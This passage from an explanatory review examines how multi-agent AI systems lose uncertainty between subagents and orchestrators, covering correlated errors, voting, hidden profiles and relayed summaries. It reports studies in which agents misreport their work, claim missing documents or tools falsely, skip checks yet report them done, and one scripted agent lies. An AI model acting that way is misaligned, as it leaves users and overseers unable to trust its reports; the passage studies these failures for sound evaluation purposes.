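The researchers tested this explanation by telling subagents to report any page they could not open. On questions about growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy when forced to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, far below the 89% it scored working alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model, fell from 73% to 64%. Each test used only 30 prompts, so changes this small could be due to chance, and the models are now old. Still, the results give little support to the idea that orchestrators would recover if subagents listed their failures, since the orchestrator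 also has to make good use of the list.

A subagent can also replace a failed search with a guess. GPT-5, as orchestrator, assigned a subagent to find the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is in fact a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that as its final answer.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted faults in the messages between agents instead of in the tools. In some of their 29,000 runs, a supervisor agent delegated work to a worker agent, which sent back evidence. When that evidence was lost or late, every failure that followed came with an immediate sign that something was wrong. When it arrived with parts missing, 76.2% of the failures came with no such sign. A missing report is therefore safer in one respect than an incomplete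 one, because the software can detect that a report hasn't arrived but not that part of it has been left out.

These rates were measured under deliberate sabotage, so they don't show how often messages lose content in normal use. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,062 ordinary coding runs by Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents switched on, and found 804 coordination failures. In 42 cases, at most 4% of runs, a subagent failed to finish its work and the main agent neither retried it nor took it over. In 18 cases, the main agent declared the job complete without checking all the requirements. Li and colleagues recorded only one hand-off that lost information, but their count, like MAST's, can easily miss doubts that left no trace.

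### Agents that can't see each other's files

For *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,500 runs of agent teams across 488 scenarios. The agents ran in Claude Code with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Codex with two versions of GPT-5.6, and in Cursor, another coding agent, with Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in a separate container with its own documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only through messages. The researchers used the traces to derive A2-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 ways such teams go wrong.

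They scored each run at three levels. The first is the record of events in the agents' environments, such as tool calls and file changes. The second is whether the finished work is correct, and the third is how each agent behaved in its messages. Comparing the first and third levels shows whether an agent that wrote "I have no access" or "the document was not provided" was right.

Each agent in these scenarios acts for a different person or organisation, and some have opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller. An orchestrator and its subagents all work for the same person. The scenarios closest to that arrangement are the 224 legal ones and the 48 involving customer records, in which a lead agent gathers material from cooperating specialists and produces one result. Even there, the lead finds the specialists in a directory, whereas an orchestrator creates its subagents and writes their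 briefs. Shekkizhar and colleagues also say that their claims are about which failures occur, not how often they occur.

A common failure is filing the work while a request is still outstanding. In a legal scenario about market shares, the lead asked its specialists for help, waited four times and then filed its memo. The specialist that held the main expert report was waiting for a colleague. By the time it tried to send its assessment, the exchange had closed, so it saved the assessment in its own folder. The share of runs with this failure rose with team size, because larger teams have more requests open at once.

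Waiting for every subagent to finish is also risky. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code assigned 20 subagents to rebuild parts of a program and waited for the whole batch. When the 40-minute limit ran out, only two subagents had reported back, and the main agent had not checked or combined anything. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Lead agents also reported documents as missing when they had never asked for them. In another run of the market-share scenario, a Codex lead listed an expert report and a spreadsheet of sales data under "not reviewed because not provided". Two specialists had these documents, but the lead had not contacted either of them. In a customer-record scenario, a lead recorded a case as pending because several functions, including marketing, "did not issue records", but it had sent none of its four messages to the marketing agent.

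Whether a lead asked for a document depended mostly on whether the task named the specialist's documents, and much less on whether the directory listed the specialist. In 46 of the legal runs, Codex leads sent no messages and never mentioned the listed agents. An orchestrator could make the same mistake by writing "no certificate available" when it had never sent a subagent to the register.

Third, a subagent may wrongly report that it cannot do something. In one task, a team had to find out who had won the 2026 World Cup, and only one specialist, a Cursor agent, could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, the agent told the lead that it could not use the web and suggested asking two other agents, neither of which had access. It never tried downloading a page from the command line, which worked for a Codex agent in the same position. On one group of these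 tasks, teams averaged 1.00 when only the Codex agent had web access and 0.67 when only the Cursor agent did.

The Cursor agent truthfully reported that its lookups had been blocked, but it drew too broad a conclusion from that. The lead could have asked which tools the agent had tried. When a second agent without access confirms such a claim, the two can reach false agreement.

Some of these failures have counterparts in MAST, whose systems had a single orchestrator. Shekkizhar and colleagues match early filing and the failure to check a peer's claim with two of MAST's verification failures. They found no match for false claims that a document is missing or that a capability is absent, and they attribute such new failures to separate principals, private information or restricted environments. Subagents often have private information and restricted environments, so the same failures could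 easily occur under an orchestrator, although their study doesn't test this.

### Whether agents check one another's claims

A2-Failures found that no agent in any run re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one web task, the lead accepted passages that its specialists had quoted from news sites, noted "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", and filed the answer without opening any of the sites. The quotations were genuine and the answer was correct, but the lead would have had the same grounds for confidence if a specialist had made the quotations up.

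Agents did repeat calculations, compare claims with their own records and question one another, so the finding is narrower than it may sound. In a shopping scenario, a merchant's agent said that most of an order had to wait 18 days for new stock. The buyer's agent noticed that a public warehouse listing contradicted this and asked how many units the warehouse held. In many scenarios, agents could check claims only by asking questions, because the evidence was in another agent's container. The researchers relied on automatic tagging to search the traces, with people verifying the important labels, so they may have missed a rare check, though they are less likely to have missed a habit of checking.

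Stojanovska and colleagues did see orchestrators ask for a second answer. GPT-5 sent the same task out again in up to 54% of cases on one set of growth questions. But on questions about recent facts, orchestrators repeated 8.6% of all tasks and 8.8% of those that a subagent had answered correctly, so they were no more likely to repeat a task after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

Open disagreement was rarer, at about 3% of answers, and more accurate, since orchestrators very seldom disputed a correct answer. When they did, it could be because they wrongly relied on their own memory. For example, one orchestrator rejected a subagent's correct publication date of 2016 because it remembered the date as 2022.

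An agent may notice a contradiction and still not act on it. In the shopping scenario, the buyer's agent accepted the merchant's refusal, although the warehouse had 40 units and the order was for eight. In a security incident, an analyst's logs showed that the attack came through one server, but the lead had isolated another. The analyst objected, and the lead refused to change course. The analyst's final record identified the right server in its text, but the field for the isolated server named the one the lead had chosen, so someone who read only that field would not see the dispute.

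In both examples, an agent was instructed to conceal something, and all the published examples of agents noticing a contradiction and then failing to act on it come from scenarios with mixed or opposing interests. They are weak evidence about an orchestrator whose subagents share its goal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes a closer case, failed runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system built around an orchestrator. Of those runs, 90% contained evidence against the eventual error, but the agents did not use it. Because the analysis covers only failures, it can't show how often agents used such evidence and avoided an error.

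Splitting work among agents can also prevent any of them from noticing a contradiction. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested whether models could find two distant sections of a document that contradict each other. For every model that could do this alone, detection fell by at least two-thirds when the document was divided among workers. The same could happen if one subagent read the supplier's certificate and another read the trade directory. Each would report accurately on its own source, and only the orchestrator could notice the contradiction, if both reports included the dates.

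### Why the final score can look fine

Developers usually judge an agent system by its finished work, which can hide unreported errors and unchecked claims. The table gives the outcome scores, from 0 to 1, for several of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe.

| Task | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Web question | Lead filed quotations it had not checked | 1.00 |
| Market-share memo | Lead filed before hearing from the specialist with the expert report | 0.95 |
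| Zoning report | Lead called legal excerpts missing when the only other agent held them | 0.91 |
| Market-share memo, another run | Lead called documents missing without asking anyone | 0.75 |
| Customer record | Lead blamed an agent it had never contacted | 0.20 |
| Web question | The one agent with web access reported having none | 0.00 |

In the legal scenarios, the score is the share of criteria that the finished document meets. The lead can meet many of these from its own files, and a longer document tends to meet more. Replacing the lead with a different agent changed the scores considerably, whereas replacing the specialists raised them about as often as it lowered them. The customer-record score was lower because it depends on the final state of a database, including details that only the other agents could supply. The web question has only one right answer, so the false claim of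 inability reduced the team's score to zero.

Other tests can also miss such failures. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, a worker's message was missing three required pieces of evidence, and the verifying agent accepted it anyway. The final answer still matched the expected one, so a test that checked only the answer would have passed the run. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues annotated, a usage limit interrupted a subagent's search for cases that would break a program. The main agent never restarted the search, yet the program passed 147 of 148 tests.

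Agents that succeed at a task may not report their work honestly in everyday use either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the agents' logs, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check had examined the previous version.

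In another conversation, a developer's audio player produced no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio data and that this caused the silence. The agent's replacement code then compiled without errors, but this didn't show that the diagnosis was right.

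## Combining the reports of several subagents

Agents rarely re-check each other's sources, but an orchestrator can also gain confidence in an answer by giving the same question to several subagents and seeing whether they agree. If three of them report that the fourth supplier is certified, the orchestrator seems to have good grounds for writing "certified" in the table, though how good depends on where the three reports came from.

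### What three matching reports are worth

Suppose each subagent is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone looks. A report of "yes" is four times as likely when the true answer is yes (0.8) as when it is no (0.2), so it multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. If the subagents make their errors independently, three such reports raise the odds from 1:1 to 64:1:

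$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98\%$$

Now suppose one subagent did the work and the other two copied its answer. The copies would have matched the first report whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

The orchestrator reads the same three words in both cases but should act differently. With the invented penalties used earlier, 1 for a check and 10 for an unchecked error, it should accept an answer that is 98% likely to be correct and check one that is 80% likely to be correct. If it mistakes the copies for independent reports, it skips the check and its expected loss is 2 instead of 1.

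Most real reports fall somewhere between independent reports and exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) analyzes these cases for weaker reports, each right 65% of the time. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth as evidence, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The last column applies the paper's weights to a question with even prior odds.

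| Correlation between the reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 removes more than 40% of the evidence that three reports appear to provide.

### Why subagents make the same mistakes

Subagents that work separately can rely on the same source. All three might find the trade directory that wrongly lists the supplier as certified, or they might cite three websites that copied one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most of the copying came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication, which a subagent may not notice when it lists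 its sources.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested a formula that combines reports as if they were independent. A small Claude model estimated a company's revenue from invented memos, and the formula combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the formula narrowed the range as if each report were new evidence. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, it did so 93% of the time.

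Combining 32 readings of a memo mostly failed to cancel out the reading errors, because the same model tended to misread the same memo in the same way (the correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72). Going from one reading to 32 reduced the variance of the error by 18%. If the reading errors had been independent, the reduction would have been about 65%.

Agents running the same model can also make the same arbitrary choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

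Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between $m$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

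With $m = 9$ and $\rho = 0.391$, the result is 2.18. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, so better subagents may be less independent of one another. These studies tested models on fixed sets of questions. Subagents that search for evidence can find different sources, which might make their errors less alike, but they might also all rely on the same top search result.

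### Telling copies from confirmations

An orchestrator cannot generally tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Bara proves this for two matching reports. If each is right 80% of the time, the probability that their shared answer is correct is 80% when one copies the other and 94% when they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same number in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

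Similar wording is a poor clue that reports share a source, because independent subagents can use the same words and copies can be rephrased. Bara tested a program that estimated how many sources lay behind four reports by grouping similar explanations. Changing only the wording raised its estimate by 1.4 groups on average, while increasing the real number of sources from one to four raised it by 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial, with explanations written from templates, but it shows that the method can fail badly.

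The best current models can calculate the right probability from several reports if they have the necessary information. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three pure copies as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, the two strong models still took it into account but matched the exact answer in fewer than half of the cases.

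A subagent's report does not normally include any of this information, so a developer might tell the orchestrator to count each source only once. That instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. However, when several reports shared a source label but had independent errors, it made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence.

Models can also overreact to being told that reports share a source. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people. It accepted 64% of them after one news report and 76% after three identical ones, but none when a note explained that the three were reprints of a single story. Three copies of a story are no more evidence than one, so correcting for the copying should have returned acceptance to about 64%. The note may have made the model treat the story itself as unreliable.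 With the smaller models, three copies raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, and the note made no significant difference.

### What a vote means after agents have talked

Communication adds another source of shared error. Lin and colleagues point out that the same share of votes can come from many separate assessments or from one early, confident message that the other agents adopted. Models also tend to agree more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), 85% to 96% of model groups ended up unanimous, depending on the type of model, compared with 51% of human groups in which everyone spoke. If groups nearly always agree, one group's agreement is weak evidence that its answer is right.

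Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, tested how a group's arrangement, or topology, changes the meaning of a vote. They combined four small open-weight models with five prompting styles to create 20 agents. Groups of these agents answered questions from five standard tests, and each group's final answer was the most common one.

The agents worked in five topologies. They answered independently, debated, or formed a chain in which each agent saw all the earlier answers. In a tree, answers passed upward through several levels. In the hub-and-spoke topology, which is the closest to an orchestrator with subagents, one agent read the others' separate answers before giving its own.

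The share of agents behind the winning answer could understate or overstate the chance that the answer was correct. On school mathematics problems, independent agents that got a question wrong tended to give different wrong answers, so the correct answer could win with a modest share of the vote, and the group was right more often than that share would imply. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, agents in a chain often converged on the same wrong answer, so a large majority was less reliable than it looked.

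Average accuracy can hide this. The table shows what happened on TruthfulQA to agents that had been right or wrong when they answered alone.

| Topology | Right alone, then wrong | Wrong alone, then right | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 25.6% | 11.1% | +3.2 points |
| Chain | 31.7% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Hub and spoke | 23.1% | 6.0% | −0.2 points |
| Tree | 30.5% | 7.5% | −0.3 points |

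Much of the first column probably reflects ordinary variation between runs, although Huang and colleagues attribute it to communication. In the hub-and-spoke topology, every agent except the hub answers without seeing anyone else's answer, yet 23.1% of the correct answers became wrong. The chain's 31.7% is therefore better read as about nine points above that background rate.

The topology also affected how often two agents were right or wrong together. Compared with independent answering, a chain raised the correlation between them by 18 percentage points and a debate by 12, but hub and spoke raised it by only 1, which is encouraging for builders who keep their subagents apart until they report. *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) reports that small Llama models tended to reuse other agents' answers without verifying them, which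 is one way errors can spread through a chain.

Huang and colleagues then built CAGE-CAL, a program that estimates how likely a group's answer is to be right. It represents the agents as a network, with links for who saw whose answer and for how often each pair had succeeded or failed together on similar questions. It builds a second network from a run in which the same agents answered alone, and a trained model uses the difference between the two networks to adjust the estimate.

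| Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 18.0 points | 72.8% |
| Share of the vote, rescaled | 7.0 points | 72.6% |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 points | 83.6% |

Rescaling the vote share to match past accuracy, without a network, achieved most of the improvement in calibration, reducing the error from 18.0 to 7.0 points. But rescaling did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, which CAGE-CAL did much better. CAGE-CAL also still performed well on topologies that were not used in its training, with a calibration error of 6.6 points and an AUROC of 82.2%.

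Comparing the real run with agents answering alone helped CAGE-CAL surprisingly little. Its AUROC was 81.3% with only the network from the real run and 81.9% with the network from the solo answers added, so a developer could probably skip the extra run. The larger obstacle is that CAGE-CAL learns from questions with known answers and is given the name of the test each question came from. An orchestrator vetting suppliers has no known answers to train it on and no test name to give it.

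### When the deciding fact is in one report

Correlated errors make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Subagents can also agree on the wrong answer when each has reasoned correctly from what it knows. Suppose four subagents compare suppliers A and B. All four know the same two points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. If every point carries equal weight, each subagent sees two points against one and recommends A. The full evidence favours B by four points to two, but the orchestrator receives four votes for A, which together count each shared point four times.

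Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces its use in research on groups to work by Stasser and Titus. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to share facts that support the option they prefer. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups were significantly less likely to choose correctly when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them.

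Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which the agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have outweighed them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts led them to the wrong option.

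A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups failed because they did not pool the facts or did not act on them. Anthropic doesn't say how often an agent kept a decisive fact to itself and how often the others heard it and ignored it. An orchestrator would need a different fix for each problem, since a better report would help only with the first. The agents also voted as equals, so the results do not show how well an orchestrator would have done after reading four separate reports.

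Adding confidence scores to the recommendations would not necessarily solve this. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), agents held separate specifications and had to predict whether these specifications were compatible. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, even though two of the three models reported their own probabilities exactly. Passing on the specifications themselves gave the right answer in all 60. If one agent knows only the shape of a plug and another only the shape of a socket, neither can say much about whether they fit, and averaging their estimates doesn't help.

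### Whether to believe the odd one out

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows the risk of telling the orchestrator to trust a lone subagent more, which one might do if groups miss decisive facts because they defer to the majority. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' areas overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

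The listeners' accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models, a smaller Claude family, fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, but all the listeners saw the same scouts repeatedly, an advantage an orchestrator seldom has with its subagents. Subagents are more likely to be mistaken than dishonest, but one that keeps using an outdated directory could mislead the orchestrator in much the same way.

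In both experiments, one report may disagree with the other three. In the hidden-profile task, that report contains the decisive fact, so more trust leads the agent to the right choice. In the scout task, it may be the lie, and more trust leads to the wrong choice. Making the agent more sceptical helps in the scout task but hurts in the hidden-profile task. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both failures, and compares the situation to courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

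The content of the disagreement could separate the two cases. A lying scout contradicts another scout who saw the same road, whereas an agent with a private fact usually contradicts nobody, because the others never looked at that fact. Their agreement is therefore no evidence against it. An orchestrator can use this distinction only if each subagent reports what it examined. If three subagents read the trade directory and a fourth opened the expired certificate, the vote is three to one for "certified", even though the three never saw the certificate. The orchestrator should still open the certificate itself, because a mistake about a fact that only one subagent has seen is the easiest to miss.

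### Forecasts that lost the doubt

Two cases from prediction markets show both kinds of failure in more realistic forecasts. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They tested five ways of organising the agents, using the same tools for each and no web search.

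One question concerned the price of crude oil in April, and the answer turned out to be yes. Three independent agents gave "yes" an average probability of 58%, an orchestrator with specialists gave it 55%, and a pipeline of agents working in sequence gave it 85%. But agents that debated ended at 12%, and agents that had to keep revising until they agreed ended at 15%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe this as the collapse of a correct minority view under pressure to agree. That is plausible, but the published figures compare separate systems and do not show that any agent in the debate first favoured "yes" and then gave in.

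The other question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would win by more than 7.5 points, which they did. Four of the five systems answered 50% because they had no useful information. The fifth was a pipeline in which one agent researched the question, a second analysed the research and a third made the forecast. It answered 25%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that the last agent had difficulty remaining noncommittal once the earlier ones had produced an analysis, even one with almost no evidence behind it.

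These case studies were chosen from the questions on which the five systems disagreed most, so they can't show how often either failure happens. Over all 100 questions, the pipeline had the lowest average error of the five, but the differences between the systems were too small to confirm with a sample of this size. The football forecast is still a clear example of confidence laundering. The first agent had almost nothing to report, and after two hand-offs the pipeline had turned that lack of evidence into a 75% chance that the Bills would fall short.

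## What the human is finally told

The orchestrator reports to the purchasing manager in a single message, the last point where the expiry date can be lost. If the subagent never reported the date, careful wording in that message will not restore it.

The human may not know that subagents did the work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item on Claude Opus 5, reports Anthropic's claim that the model has become better at delegating to subagents without being told to. Someone who never asked for delegation has little reason to wonder whether any uncertainty was lost in the handoffs.

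### What a person can look up

Like Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot keeps traces. It shows users a raw record of the agent's actions, the tools it called and the files it changed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that this is not enough, because a log lists events in order and leaves the user to work out which ones matter to the request. They suggest grouping the agent's actions by goal and attaching direct evidence to the finished work, such as screenshots or short replays. A screenshot of the fourth supplier's certificate would show the expiry date, whatever the two agents had written about it.

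*Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, a guide for users of Claude Code, explains why the summary alone is weak evidence. The model that did the work also writes the summary, and it may mistakenly report something it never did. The guide distinguishes the summary from the diff (the line-by-line record of code changes) and the test output, which a programmer can often check quickly. A purchasing manager has no diff and would have to reopen the certificates.

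Sometimes the human can see more than the orchestrator. In a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Agent offers to run sub-agent but cant see results in 'user-visible summary'*, a user describes a main agent that ran a subagent to audit some files. The main agent then replied that it could not see the subagent's checklist, which had gone to the user, and that it would audit the files itself. This is a single report, but an orchestrator that can't see a subagent's output could summarise work it has never read.

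Asking a question is quicker than reading a log. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes tests in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that models skipped checks and then reported the results as checked. Their reports fooled other AI systems that reviewed them, yet the models admitted the failures immediately when confronted. Greenblatt's tasks were harder and stranger than everyday ones, so the failures may be less common in normal use. Even so, a question like "Did you find this supplier on the official register?" seems quick enough to be worth asking. It only works if the agent has the answer, so an orchestrator that had read only "certified" would need to resume the subagent and ask it.

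### Rewriting for a human reader

At the end of their chains of 100 relays, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the final message to a fresh copy of the model and told it to share the message with a human reader. For the article about library renovations, the average number of surviving items went from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 26.

The model probably couldn't have done better, because it had only about 50 words and no access to the original. Any vote count or quotation it added would have been a guess, so a large recovery would have been more worrying than none. A real orchestrator can question the subagent or open the source, but it first has to notice that something is missing.

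The last step did change the tone of some texts. In another of their studies, the chains began with social media posts about leaving a job, each written to express one emotion. After 100 relays, a model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious. After the single rewrite for a human, it classified 27% of them as anxious and 55% as hopeful. The share of angry posts classified as angry fell from 94% to 59%, while the share for joyful posts barely changed.

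The judge had to choose among five emotions and had no neutral option, so it might have labelled a merely calmer post "hope". That doesn't fully explain the shift, because the anxious posts also moved from clearly negative to clearly positive on a separate scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful makes them cheerful with people, but they did not test this. They also did not test caveats, and a worried post about a new job is quite different from a note about a lapsed certificate. Still, an orchestrator that softened bad news this way could lose a warning that every earlier agent had preserved.

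### What readers make of relayed text

For each type of content, Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Some read the original text, and others read a version that had gone through 100 relays and the final rewrite. The results therefore reflect the whole chain, and a system with two relays might have a much smaller effect.

Readers of the original library article answered, on average, 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version knew how much the city would spend (78%) and what share of residents supported the plan (88%), but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it. He had also warned that the budget would probably grow. In most cases, the text these readers saw probably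 no longer mentioned him.

Readers rated the information in the relayed article as less sufficient than that in the original (2.86 versus 3.49 out of 7), but their support for the renovation was about the same.

The credibility results come from a different experiment, in which each participant read one hedged and one assertive text about artificial sweeteners. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

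| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

This is partly reassuring for the assertive text, because relaying had toned down claims such as "irrefutable fact", and readers were right to find the calmer version more believable. The hedged text is more troubling, because relaying made it firmer without any new evidence, and readers thought the firmer version had the more appropriate level of confidence.

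However, the hedged originals were awkward to read, and readers may have been reacting to the style. One began with sweeteners that "might be considered by some as potential substitutes for sugar", and more caveats followed. The experiment doesn't show that one plain caveat, such as "the register did not load", would make a report less credible. The extra credibility also didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners.

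Ghafouri and Ferrara combine the two findings and conclude that relayed text looks better while containing less. The evidence for each claim comes from different texts, because they did not measure recall for the sweetener texts or credibility for the news article. Readers may have noticed a gap in the article because of its length. It had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, whereas the sweetener texts were originally under 60 words. If so, the supplier table is more like the sweetener texts, since "certified" fills its cell and leaves no visible gap.

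Readers also noticed when a debate had lost one of its sides. They rated an article about a controversial campus speaker 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly in the original and 4.46 after relaying, a difference of 1.78 standard deviations. For the privacy article with three views, the rating for fair treatment of several perspectives fell from 5.90 to 4.85 (0.92 standard deviations). It is harder to spot that a supplier's entry has lost a disagreement between a trade directory and a certificate, because readers don't expect one there as they do in an argument about free speech.

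### What users say about their agents

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for complaints from users whose agent had handled a delegated task in a way they did not expect. A model sorted the posts and found 4,367 that described such a failure, with 6,623 separate instances among them. The researchers grouped these instances into a taxonomy of 23 types of failure called MANDATE. The table shows the types that concern reporting and asking.

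| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Expressed more certainty than it had grounds for | 3.6% |
| Misreported the state of files or systems | 3.2% |
| Misreported which tools it had | 3.1% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |
| Cited a source that did not support the claim | 0.8% |
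| Judged its own work too generously | 0.5% |

In about a fifth of the reported failures, excluding the two rows about asking, the agent gave the user a wrong or overconfident account. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it had missed one.

MANDATE has no category for cases where an orchestrator drops a subagent's doubt. Its only category about subagents covers agents that start too many of them or give them too much power. This doesn't mean that dropped doubts are rare. A user sees only the final message and perhaps, later, the mistake, so a doubt lost between two agents looks to the user like an overconfident agent.

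For the same reason, the percentages don't reliably show how often each failure happens. People can only complain about failures they notice, and they tend to post about the dramatic ones. Mittal and colleagues make this point, and their survey supports it. They showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The ranking of failures by how commonly these users had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Unjustified certainty made up only 3.6% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 17 people who were asked about it had experienced it.

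The survey's most important finding for this topic is that participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 failure categories, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Misreported actions and consequential steps taken without asking were both among the serious, hard-to-notice failures.

This correlation may be partly imagined, since almost half of the 365 ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Rare failures could therefore seem more serious and harder to notice because few of the raters had experienced them. There were only 14 to 17 ratings per category, too few to show how much of the correlation is real.

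Participants who had dealt with misreporting tended to start checking the agent's work by hand. Another participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, now always reads the diff before accepting a change instead of trusting the agent's summary. These checks protect the user but take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

### What Anthropic tests before release

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". An earlier card, for Fable 5, included a test of honesty in code summaries. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to that card, 4.6% of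 Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That is a large improvement in something that matters for the final message, but other kinds of honesty did not improve with it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 more often follow instructions to assert something they know is false, if they judge the harm to be low. When answering factual questions from memory, they decline less often than Mythos 5 did, so they give more right answers and more wrong ones. An orchestrator that seldom says "I don't know" is poorly suited to passing a subagent's doubt on to the human.

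None of these results shows whether an orchestrator passes on a subagent's failure. The September card lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities. Its honesty section covers invented facts, statements made under pressure, bias towards the model's own work and copying answers. No heading in the card mentions a test of reporting on subagents, although a broader section, such as the one on misleading users, could include some cases.

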